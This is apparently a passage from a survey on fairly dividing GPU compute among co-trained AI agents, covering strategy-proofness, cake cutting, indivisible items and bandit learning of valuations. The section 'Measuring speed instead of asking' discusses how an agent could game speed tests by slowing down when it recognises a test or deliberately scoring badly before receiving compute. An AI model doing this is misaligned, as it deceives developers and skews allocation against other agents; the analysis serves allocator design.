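Mo and colleagues call OEF's equal-speed version strategy-proof, but their definition covers only users who exaggerate their speedups. Exaggerating does hurt an agent under this rule, because an agent that seems faster appears to need less hardware to reach the common speed. For the same reason, an agent can gain by understating its speedups.

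If agent 1 claims a speedup of $k_1$ and agent 2 claims $k_2$, and $k_1$ is below $k_2$, agent 1 gets the slow GPU and a fraction $a$ of the fast one, where

$$1 + k_1a = k_2(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{k_2-1}{k_1+k_2}.$$

With truthful reports, both agents train at a speed of $15/7$, or about 2.14. If agent 1 claims 1.5 instead of 2, its share of the fast GPU rises from $4/7$ to $8/13$ and its true speed rises to $29/13$, or about 2.23. Agent 2 can gain much more. Claiming 3 instead of 5 raises its speed by 40%, and claiming just above 2 would raise it by almost 75%.

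| Version of OEF | Reports | Agent 1's true speed | Agent 2's true speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-envy | both truthful | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| No-envy | agent 1 claims 4 | 1.75 | 3.125 | 4.875 |
| Equal-speed | both truthful | 2.14 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| Equal-speed | agent 1 claims 4 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 4.67 |
| Equal-speed | agent 1 claims 1.5 | 2.23 | 1.92 | 4.15 |
| Equal-speed | agent 2 claims 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.8 |

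The paper's proof relies on a lying agent's true speed being lower than the speed it reports, which holds for an agent that exaggerates its speedup but not for one that understates it. An older theorem already ruled out a complete fix. Schummer, in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains*, proved that for two agents with linear preferences, any strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule is dictatorial, meaning one agent always gets its way. The equal-speed version is efficient in the running example and is not dictatorial, so an agent must be able to gain from some lie.

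When reports are truthful, the equal-speed version also produces the earlier equal-value split, in which agent 2 envies agent 1. A table in the paper lists OEF as both envy-free and strategy-proof, but an operator has to choose one version, and the equal-speed version is neither fully envy-free nor fully strategy-proof.

### Tests on 24 GPUs

Mo and colleagues tested OEF by training image classifiers and language models on eight RTX 3070s, eight 3080s and eight 3090s. In one test of the equal-speed version, four users trained at almost the same speed, measured relative to the slowest GPU, when all were honest. When a user training LSTM language models exaggerated its speedup, its speed fell and the honest users' speeds rose, but total speed fell by about 10%. No user in the tests understated its speedup.

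Under the no-envy version, every user's estimated speed was highest with its own share. One user's share was worth 1.58 times as much to it as another user's. With 20 users, estimated total speed was up to 20% higher under this version than under Gavel and Gandiva_fair. The measured gain was larger, up to 32%, because OEF also places jobs on machines more carefully. The equal-speed version's shares were about as efficient as the older schedulers', and better placement increased speed by up to 10%.

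A strategy-proof rule could have a large advantage in practice if users would otherwise lie. These experiments do not measure that advantage because they compare the schedulers when users mostly tell the truth.

### Throwing compute away

A developer who is willing to waste hardware can have both envy-freeness and strategy-proofness while still responding to reports. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, start from the split $x^*$ that maximises the product of the agents' values. For each agent $i$, they also find the split $x^{-i}$ that would maximise the product if agent $i$ were absent. Agent $i$ then keeps only this fraction of its bundle:

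$$f_i = \prod_{j\ne i}\frac{v_j(x^*)}{v_j(x^{-i})}.$$

The more an agent's presence costs the others, the more it gives up. To see why lying doesn't help, multiply the fraction by the agent's value for its full bundle:

$$f_i\,v_i(x^*) = \frac{v_i(x^*)\prod_{j\ne i}v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j\ne i}v_j(x^{-i})}.$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the denominator. If it reports its true valuation, the numerator is the product that the rule maximises. The result holds whenever doubling a bundle doubles its value, and Cole and colleagues prove that the outcome is also envy-free if valuations are additive. Themis's auctions hold back part of each winning bid for the same purpose.

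Agents can lose a large share of their market bundles under this mechanism. In the running example, agent 1 keeps 62.5% of its bundle and agent 2 keeps half, so they train at 0.94 and 1.88. Both would be better off with the identical split, which gives them 1.5 and 3. With two agents, the mechanism beats the identical split only if the fractions of the pool's value that they get in the market multiply to more than one half. Here the product of 0.5 and 0.625 is only about 0.31. For the product to exceed one half, the agents would have to want quite different hardware, which seems to be rare among GPU types.

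Cole and colleagues give a rule that guarantees every agent at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of its market value. They also prove that, with $n$ agents, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee every agent more than $(n+1)/(2n)$ of that value, which is 75% for two agents and 55% for ten.

### Why fixed proportions help

When agents need resources in fixed proportions, Dominant Resource Fairness is envy-free, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. Parkes and colleagues prove that even a group of agents cannot gain by lying together.

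In the earlier example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory, agent 1 needs 1 CPU and 4 GB per task and runs three tasks. If it claims to need 2 CPUs per task, the rule gives it 4.5 CPUs but only 9 GB, enough for 2.25 tasks. If it claims to need only half a CPU, it gets 14.4 GB but only 1.8 CPUs, enough for 1.8 tasks. Either lie gives it more of one resource than it can use and too little of the other.

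This safeguard doesn't apply to GPU types, because a job can usually run on any of them. In the running example, extra time on either GPU always helps an agent, so a lie that gets it more time on one type can easily leave it better off.

The safeguard also fails if an agent cannot run part of a task. Parkes and colleagues prove that, in this case, no strategy-proof rule can be Pareto efficient and limit envy to one task's worth of resources. Their alternative hands out resources for one task at a time, choosing the recipient so that the largest share any agent holds of any resource stays as small as possible. This rule is Pareto efficient, limits envy to one task's worth of resources and satisfies the sharing incentive, but agents can sometimes gain by lying.

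### Truthful division of machine time

With fixed GPU types, a developer can always fall back on the identical split. That split is harder to make when the value of machine time varies from moment to moment, because the developer must rely on the agents to report when their values change.

In the earlier example, two agents share a GPU for 24 hours. Agent 1 values all hours equally, while agent 2 values each of the first 12 hours three times as much as each later hour. The developer divides the day into periods in which both agents' reported values are constant, then gives agent 2 the earlier half of each period and agent 1 the later half. If both agents are honest, agent 2 gets the first six hours of each 12-hour period, which it values at half the total. If agent 2 claims to value all hours equally, the whole day becomes one period and it gets the first 12 hours, which it values at 75%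 of the total.

In *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved that no deterministic cake-cutting rule can be both strategy-proof and proportional, even for two agents that value every moment and even if the rule can discard time. This also rules out a deterministic, strategy-proof rule that divides the whole cake without envy.

Some simple valuations are exceptions. Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia found a strategy-proof and envy-free rule for agents that value some periods equally and the rest at nothing. Bu and colleagues found another for agents whose values change in steps and only in one direction over time. The second rule could suit agents that always prefer earlier hours.

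Query-based protocols are even more vulnerable because an agent can adapt its lies from one query to the next. Bu and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a bounded number of queries can be both strategy-proof and envy-free. Ye's envy-free protocol has a bound of order $n^3$, so it cannot be strategy-proof.

A weaker goal is to make lying risky. In cut-and-choose, a cutter that lies may get less than half the value if it misjudges the other agent. Bu and colleagues extend this to an envy-free rule for any number $n$ of agents, under which any lie that might benefit the liar could also leave it with less than $1/n$ of the value. This protection depends on agents not knowing each other's valuations, which may be a poor assumption for copies of one model trained on similar objectives.

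Randomness offers a stronger guarantee. Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz proposed dividing the cake into $n$ bundles that every agent values equally, according to the agents' reports, and then assigning the bundles at random. An honest agent therefore never envies another. An agent that lies gains nothing on average, because a randomly chosen bundle has an expected value to it of $1/n$ of the total, however the cake was divided. But an honest agent also gets only $1/n$, so agents gain nothing from valuing different things. Bu and colleagues add that some agents may like or dislike risk, and that agents may not trust the source of randomness.

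### Truthful division of whole items

When items are indivisible, an agent can easily gain by lying in round-robin picking. Suppose agent 1 values evaluation slots A, B, C and D at 5, 4, 2 and 1, while agent 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. If agent 1 picks first and both are honest, agent 1 gets A and C, worth 7. If agent 1 takes B first instead, agent 2 takes C, and agent 1 can still take A, so it gets A and B, worth 9.

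In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017) worked out every deterministic strategy-proof rule that divides all the items between two agents with additive valuations. Each rule fixes in advance the sets of options agents pick from and the bundles they may swap if both prefer to.

These rules are so rigid that, with enough items, none of them can guarantee EF1, or even that removing 100 items would eliminate envy. Another common standard is the maximin share, the most an agent could guarantee itself by sorting the items into $n$ bundles and receiving the worst one. With two agents and $m$ items, no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee both agents more than a fraction of order $1/m$ of this share. A rule that lets one agent pick a single item and gives the other agent the rest comes close to this limit.

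Lotteries can be much fairer. A rule is truthful in expectation if lying never raises an agent's average result. Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, give such a rule for two agents, and its outcome is always EF1. One way to achieve this is as follows:

1. Pair the items by agent 1's ranking, so that its first and second choices form a pair, its third and fourth form another, and so on. Do the same with agent 2's ranking.
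2. Sort the items into two bundles so that each pair from either ranking is split between them. This is always possible.
3. Toss a coin to decide who gets which bundle.

Each agent has an equal chance of getting every item, whatever it reports, so lying cannot raise the value it gets on average. Either bundle is EF1 for either agent, because the bundle's item from each pair is worth at least as much to that agent as the other bundle's item from the next pair.

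Equal chances are not enough to guarantee EF1 with three agents. Bu and Tao designed a different rule for three agents, under which no agent envies another after we add one item to its own bundle and remove one from the other agent's. For $n$ agents, their guarantee allows adding $(n-1)^2$ items and removing $n-1$. With ten agents that means adding 81 and removing nine, so the guarantee is of little use unless there are hundreds of items.

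Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, start from a strategy-proof but unfair rule in which each agent picks one item and the last agent also takes everything left over. Rotating the order gives every agent an equal chance of being last. The mechanism keeps each agent's overall chance of getting each item but replaces the lopsided outcomes with more balanced ones. Its outcome guarantees every agent

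$$\frac{1}{H_{n-1}+2}, \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

of its maximin share, or about 21% for ten agents. Bu and Tao's earlier guarantee was $1/n$, or 10%. The new mechanism needs only rankings. For two agents, a separate mechanism guarantees two thirds.

Complete freedom from envy is more realistic with many items. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) presents a randomized rule that is truthful in expectation and finds an envy-free split when there are many items and the agents' values are random. The paper leaves open whether a rule could do this while giving agents no reason to lie even when they know the random outcome.

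A mechanism can combine Pareto efficiency with EF1 and truthfulness in expectation only in simple cases. Bu and Tao achieve all three when every agent assigns each item one of the same two values, such as a high value for a relevant test and a low one for any other. With three possible values, no mechanism can guarantee all three properties, even for two agents.

### When every agent plays strategically

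A rule that rewards lies can still produce fair results. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own report. When agents have additive values, round-robin always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium allocation is still EF1. In the example with four slots, agent 1's lie gets it A and B and leaves agent 2 with C and D. Agent 2 envies agent 1, but would not if B were removed from agent 1's bundle, because A is agent 2's least favourite slot.

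The envy-cycle method is less reliable. *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser, 2026) studies several versions of it, including one in which the agent whose turn it is receives the item it reports valuing most. With two agents and three identical items, this version has no equilibrium, because one agent always gets at most one item and could get two by changing its report.

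The paper therefore examines what happens when an agent makes its best response, the report that gets it the most value given the others' reports. A split is $\alpha$-EF1 for an agent if the agent values its own bundle at no less than $\alpha$ times its value for any other bundle with some one item removed. The table gives the guarantees for an agent with an additive valuation.

| How the method selects items | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 or more agents |
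|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of items and agents | EF1 | none | none |
| By the reported values | 1/2-EF1 | 1/3-EF1 | none |
| By a separate list from each agent | EF1 | 1/3-EF1 | none |

In the counterexample with four agents and three items, agent 4 gets nothing whatever it reports. Its report only decides whether the last item goes to agent 2, which already has one, or to agent 3, which has none. If agent 4 reports honestly, agent 3 gets the item and the split is EF1. But a dishonest report that gives agent 2 a second item is also a best response, because agent 4 gets nothing either way.

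This failure seems fairly fragile. If the agent whose turn it is chooses its item, and every other agent reports some value for every item, a best response guarantees at least $1/(2n-2)$-EF1. Amanatidis and colleagues also show that when agents choose their items, an agent making a best response gets at least $n/(2n-1)$ of its maximin share, or 57% for four agents.

For divisible hardware, agents can bid instead of reporting valuations. Each agent divides a fixed budget among the machines and gets a share of each machine in proportion to its bid on that machine. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, analyse this game for users who bid strategically. *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game* proves that in any equilibrium, each agent values its own bundle at least 82.8% as much as any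 other agent's bundle.

With two agents and equal budgets, there is no envy in equilibrium, because either agent could copy the other's bids and get half of everything. In the running example, agent 1 would spend 31% of its budget on the slow GPU and agent 2 would spend 15%. They would train at about 1.57 and 3.08, for a total of 4.65. Both would do better than under the identical split, though the total is below the 5.25 that honest reports would allow.

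### Measuring speed instead of asking

A developer can measure how fast agents train instead of relying on their reports. OEF does this by running a job for a few small batches on each type of GPU. However, users choose the job that represents their work, so they can pick one whose speedup favours them. Human users have gamed measurements before, such as when a search company promised dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy and some ran pointless loops to raise their utilisation.

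A job can also distort its measured speedup by running slower during the test. If agent 1 runs at half its normal speed on the slow GPU, its measured speedup rises from 2 to 4. The test is so short that agent 1 loses almost no progress, and under the no-envy version of OEF it gains as much as it would from a false report. Under the equal-speed version, agent 2 could lower its measured speedup from 5 to 3 by running at 60% of its normal speed on the fast GPU.

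If speed is measured throughout training, these tricks leave the agents that use them worse off. To keep its larger share under the no-envy version, agent 1 would have to keep using the slow GPU at half speed. It would then train at $0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$, less than the 1.5 it gets by being honest. Agent 2's trick under the equal-speed version would leave it at 1.8 instead of 2.14.

But training shows an agent's speed only on the hardware it has. When OEF has many more users than GPU types, most users get a single type, so a developer would still need to test agents on the other types occasionally. Unannounced tests would be better, since an agent that can recognise a test can slow down only during the test.

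It is unclear how likely AI agents are to try this. A model in training usually has no control over its hardware or batch size, but an agent that writes its own training code might. A language model could also change its measured speedup by varying the length of its answers, because longer answers use more memory and GPU types differ in memory as well as processing speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems unlikely to teach this trick by trial and error. GRPO, for example, compares attempts at the same task, and a later gain in compute would benefit the model regardless of which attempt caused it. But a model that knew how the developer divided compute could work out the trick by reasoning.

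Speed is also only a stand-in for what an agent values. A developer could measure how much extra compute improves each agent's scores, but an agent might then gain by doing badly on the test before it gets the extra compute and well on the test after.

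## Learning what agents value while training runs

To measure how fast an agent trains on a GPU, a developer must give it time on that GPU that no other agent can then use. A developer who learns the agents' valuations during training must therefore start dividing the hardware before knowing which splits are envy-free.

*Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) studies this problem with the example of a food bank, which learns how useful a donation is to a food pantry only after delivering it. In the paper's model, $T$ items of $m$ types arrive one at a time, and a rule must immediately assign each item to one of $n$ agents. Agent $i$ values items of type $k$ at $\mu_{ik}$ on average, with random variation from item to item. The developer sees an item's type when it arrives, but sees its value only after assigning it, and only for the agent that received it. This is a form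 of multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

For each type, the rule sets a probability $X_{ik}$ that agent $i$ gets the item. If all types are equally common, the rule is envy-free in expectation when

$$\sum_k X_{ik}\,\mu_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k X_{jk}\,\mu_{ik} \quad \text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j.$$

Procaccia and colleagues require this to hold at every step, with probability at least $1-1/T$. Regret is the total value lost compared with what a developer who knew every average from the start would get by using the best envy-free probabilities.

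### Explore, then commit

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every agent an equal chance at each of the first $T^{2/3}$ items. This is envy-free in expectation whatever the agents value, so exploring never breaks the constraint.
2. Average the observed values, and give each average a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.
3. Solve a linear program for the probabilities with the highest estimated total value that are envy-free for every valuation within the margins.
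4. Use those probabilities for all the remaining items.

The third step resembles the earlier method for a developer who knows a range for each valuation, except that the ranges now come from data.

The length of exploration balances two sources of regret. Exploring for $E$ items adds regret proportional to $E$. It also leaves errors of about $1/\sqrt E$, which add about $T/\sqrt E$ over the rest of the run. The two are equal when $E = T^{2/3}$, so the total regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

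This assumes that small errors lose little value, which is not obvious, since overlapping ranges can force agents into identical bundles. Procaccia and colleagues prove that close to the best envy-free split there is always another with almost the same total value, in which any two agents either each prefer their own bundle by a clear margin or have identical bundles. Small errors then cannot create envy, because they are too small to reverse a clear margin, and agents with identical bundles have no reason for envy however large the error. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, although the researchers expect a better analysis to reduce this.

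In the running example, suppose a million GPU hours become available one at a time, half on the slow GPU and half on the fast one. The algorithm explores for 10,000 hours, so each agent gets about 2,500 hours on each type, and the paper's formula gives a margin of about 0.23 for each value. Even if the estimates are exactly right, these margins mean that agent 1's speedup could be as high as 2.9. To be safe, the algorithm gives agent 1 about 33% of the fast hours instead of 25%, along with all the slow ones. The total over the whole run is 4.6% below the best envy-free split, while the identical split would be 14.3% below it. With only 1,000 hours of exploration, the margin would be about 1.4, the ranges would overlap, and the algorithm would use the identical split for the whole run.

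### Why envy costs more to learn than proportionality

No algorithm can do much better than $T^{2/3}$ in this setting. In the proof, agent 1 values two types of item at 2 and 3. Agent 2 values the first type at 1 and the second at either 1 or $1+T^{-1/3}$, which is 1.01 for a million items. If agent 2 values both types equally, the best envy-free split gives it all of the first type and none of the second. If it values the second type at 1.01, it also needs about 0.5% of that type to avoid envying agent 1.

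Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ trials in which agent 2 receives an item that is worth three times as much to agent 1. The developer could skip the trials and always give agent 2 the extra 0.5%, but if agent 2 didn't need it, this would waste about 5,000 in value. Either way, the loss is of order $T^{2/3}$.

With two agents, proportionality and envy-freeness are the same condition, so the limit applies to both. Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, found that proportionality becomes easier if each agent's average values for the $m$ types add up to 1. The condition is then

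$$\sum_k X_{ik}\,\mu_{ik} \ge \frac1n,$$

which depends only on how agent $i$ values the items it receives, and the developer observes those values anyway. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, which is the best possible rate.

Envy-freeness also depends on how agent $i$ values the items that other agents receive. To learn this, the developer may have to give agent $i$ items that are worth more elsewhere. Schiffer and Zhang prove that the rate for envy-freeness therefore stays at $T^{2/3}$, using three agents with these values, each divided by 42:

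| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The best envy-free split gives type B to agent 1, type A to agent 2 and type C to agent 3. Agent 2 values A and B equally, so it would envy agent 1 if it valued B even slightly more. But agent 2 never receives B under this split, so the difference would not show up in its results. Proportionality requires only that agent 2 get a value of 14, which about three quarters of type A would provide.

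For a million items, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 (1% of the items) and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 (0.1%), but the constants and logarithms omitted here could easily reverse that order. Schiffer and Zhang's algorithm begins by giving agents equal chances at $\sqrt T\log^2 T$ items, about 191,000 of the million. Their bound also multiplies $\sqrt T$ by $n^5m^3$, which is 6,561 for three agents and three types. The faster rate may therefore be of little practical use in a run of this length.

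An allocator can also let envy fade over the run instead of ruling it out in expectation at every step. In *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback*, Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues (2023) give each item to the agent with the highest bid. An agent's bid is its estimated value for the item times a multiplier that falls as the agent accumulates value. The result approaches the split that maximises the product of the agents' values, which is also the outcome of an equal-budget market. Their regret, the shortfall in the geometric mean of the agents' values, is of order $T^{2/3}$ if the algorithm explores first and $\sqrt T$ if it keeps learning throughout.

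Feedback can also be hard to collect. *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations* (Bhattacharya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that collects it from only one agent per round, choosing the agent whose answer should be most informative. The largest envy between any two agents, averaged over the rounds, still approaches the lowest possible level.

### Testing before dividing

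If all the items are available from the start, a developer can test the agents before dividing anything. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, work out how many tests two agents need for $m$ whole items worth between 0 and 1 each. Each query returns both agents' values for one item, with random noise. If some split lets both agents prefer their own bundle by at least $\Delta$, the number of queries needed to find an envy-free split is about

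$$\frac{m^{2.5}}{\Delta^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds if $\Delta$ is much larger than $m^{1/4}$, and no method can manage with substantially fewer.

For 10,000 evaluation slots and a $\Delta$ of 1,000, the formula gives 10,000 queries, or one per slot. If $\Delta$ is 2,000, it gives only 2,500, and the developer can toss a coin for each untested slot. These numbers are low because the errors in a bundle largely cancel out. A simpler analysis, which assumes that they all point the same way, would call for 100 times as many queries in both cases.

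The method multiplies agent 1's estimated value for each item by a constant and gives agent 1 the item if the result exceeds agent 2's estimated value. It sets the constant so that neither agent envies the other. With more than two agents, there are many pairs to compare, and Li and colleagues leave open how to combine the comparisons.

### Agents that need only so much

Learning what an agent values is simpler when the agent stops benefiting from resources beyond a certain amount. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) studies cluster users who know what performance they want, such as answering 95% of web requests on time, but not how much hardware this takes. A user's utility rises with the amount of hardware up to what the user needs, called its demand, and is flat after that.

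Max-min fairness meets the smallest demands in full and divides the rest equally among the other users. If four users need 10%, 28%, 40% and 50% of a cluster, they get 10%, 28%, 31% and 31%. No user envies another, because any user with a smaller share already has all it can use.

Kandasamy and colleagues aim for the sharing incentive, not envy-freeness, but one of their methods also prevents most envy when users have equal entitlements. The method uses the upper end of the margin of error as its estimate of each user's demand, so a user almost always gets either enough hardware or as much as anyone else. The exceptions are exploration rounds, when one user may get hardware while the others get none.

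The drawback is that some users hold hardware they don't need. When feedback is noisy and the relationship between hardware and performance is unknown, the wasted capacity that others could have used grows like $T^{2/3}$. A less cautious method lowers this to $\sqrt T$ but doesn't protect against users who give false feedback.

### How fast envy vanishes

A rule that is envy-free in expectation can still leave an agent envious in an actual run. Procaccia and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if values are visible only after assignment. Even when the developer knows every average, there are cases where any rule for assigning $T$ items leaves envy above $\sqrt T$ with probability at least 1/16. But if values are bounded, a rule that is envy-free in expectation at every step almost always keeps envy below $\sqrt T\log T$. For a million items, these limits are 1,000 and about 14,000, or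 0.001 and 0.014 per item.

Luck matters most when agents have identical chances. If an agent prefers its own chances by a fixed margin, its expected lead grows in proportion to $T$, while losses from bad luck grow only like $\sqrt T$. In the running example, the algorithm gives agent 1 extra fast hours as a precaution. After the million hours, these make agent 1 value its own bundle about 156,000 more than agent 2's, and bad luck is unlikely to reduce that lead by more than a few thousand.

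Zeng and Psomas (2019), in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, use a similar idea when the developer sees every agent's value for an item on arrival and knows the distribution that items come from. They start from a market with equal budgets and adjust the budgets until, for any two agents, each strictly prefers its own bundle or both have identical bundles. Each arriving item is then assigned at random, with the agents' shares in those bundles as the probabilities. The result is Pareto efficient, and for any two agents, either there is very probably no envy or removing one item ends it.

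Even if values can follow any pattern, a rule can keep envy to about $\sqrt{T\log T/n}$ for items worth at most 1. For ten agents, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 per item after 10,000 items and 0.001 after a million. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) replaces $\log T$ with $\log n$ in this bound if the developer knows the number of items and each agent's highest value for any item.

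Giving each agent an equal chance at every item also makes envy per item vanish, but it reduces efficiency. Zeng and Psomas prove that no rule with vanishing envy can reliably avoid this loss. With ten agents, some sequences of items leave every agent with little more than a tenth of the value it could have had.

Vanishing envy per item is also much weaker than EF1, because total envy can keep growing. In *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026) consider a cluster that must assign each block of spare GPU time to a machine learning team as soon as it appears. For any assignment rule, some sequence of blocks makes the probability of EF1 shrink exponentially with the number of teams. With $n$ teams, $n+1$ blocks are enough to reduce the probability of EFX to $1/n!$, or 1 in 120 for five teams.

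A split is easier to achieve if each team only has to value its own bundle nearly as much as any other team's bundle with several blocks removed. Cohen and colleagues show that giving each block to a random team among those that can use it produces such a split with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of blocks to remove is of order $\log(n/\delta)$, regardless of how many arrive. This result requires that later values not depend on earlier assignments. Neoh and Teh prove that if they can, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1, or of the same condition with more items removed.

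### Envy from the order of service

Agents with the same preferences can envy each other because of the order in which a developer serves them. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) models agents that take turns in every round, with an algorithm choosing an option for each. An option's reward varies between rounds but stays the same within a round, like the speed of a machine that changes only from day to day. The first agent's result therefore helps the algorithm choose for those that follow.

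In their example, two options have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first agent always gets option 1. If option 1's reward is at least 1/2, the second agent gets option 1 as well. Otherwise, the second agent gets option 2. The first agent averages 1/2 and the second averages 5/8, so going second is worth an extra 1/8 per round. If the order never changes, the first agent will be about 125 behind after 1,000 rounds.

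A random order in each round reduces the typical gap to about 9, and Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that envy then grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Strict alternation is only slightly better, at about 8, because it cancels the average advantage of going later but leaves differences due to luck. Letting agents that are behind go later works best. Envy then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds, even if the system can only nudge the order in that direction.

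A developer could also stop using one agent's results to help the next, but this would lose the extra 1/8 per round. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm that always keeps envy at or below 1 and preserves almost half the benefit of sharing information.

### Changing valuations and late feedback

Most of these regret bounds assume that an agent's average values stay fixed, which co-training violates. Explore-then-commit uses the first 1% of a million-item run to set the shares for the other 99%. In the running example, it gives agent 1 about 32.9% of the fast hours. If agent 1's speedup later rose to 3, it would need a third of them, slightly more than its fixed share.

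A developer could restart the algorithm at intervals. With $R$ equal stretches, the regret is of order

$$R\left(\frac TR\right)^{2/3} = R^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

so ten stretches roughly double it. But this calculation assumes that valuations change only between stretches, whereas agents in training learn continuously.

No regret bounds seem to exist for co-trained agents whose valuations change as they learn. Some related results allow other kinds of change. Kandasamy and colleagues let a user's workload vary but keep the hardware needed per unit of work fixed. Ben-Porat and colleagues let the distribution of rewards differ between rounds, but not in response to what agents received earlier.

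The closest result is the bound of about $\sqrt{T\log T/n}$ on envy, because it holds even if each new value depends on all earlier assignments. An agent's valuation can therefore change with what it has learned, and if every agent has an equal chance of receiving each item, envy per item still approaches zero as the number of items grows. However, the bound uses each item's value to the agent when the item arrived, so it doesn't account for how the agent would have developed if it had received another agent's share from the start.

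Guarantees in expectation are also less useful when there are few items, because luck is less likely to even out. Taking turns reduces the luck in who gets which item, but not in how useful each item turns out to be. Splitting divisible hardware identically avoids both problems, since it requires neither learning nor random draws.

Feedback may also arrive late, since an hour of training may not improve an agent's scores until much later. Explore-then-commit can cope with a fixed delay by continuing to give equal chances until the exploration results arrive. In the million-item example, a delay of 10,000 items would roughly double the number of items assigned this way. But if only the finished model's performance matters, the feedback arrives after the developer has assigned the last item and can improve only the next run.
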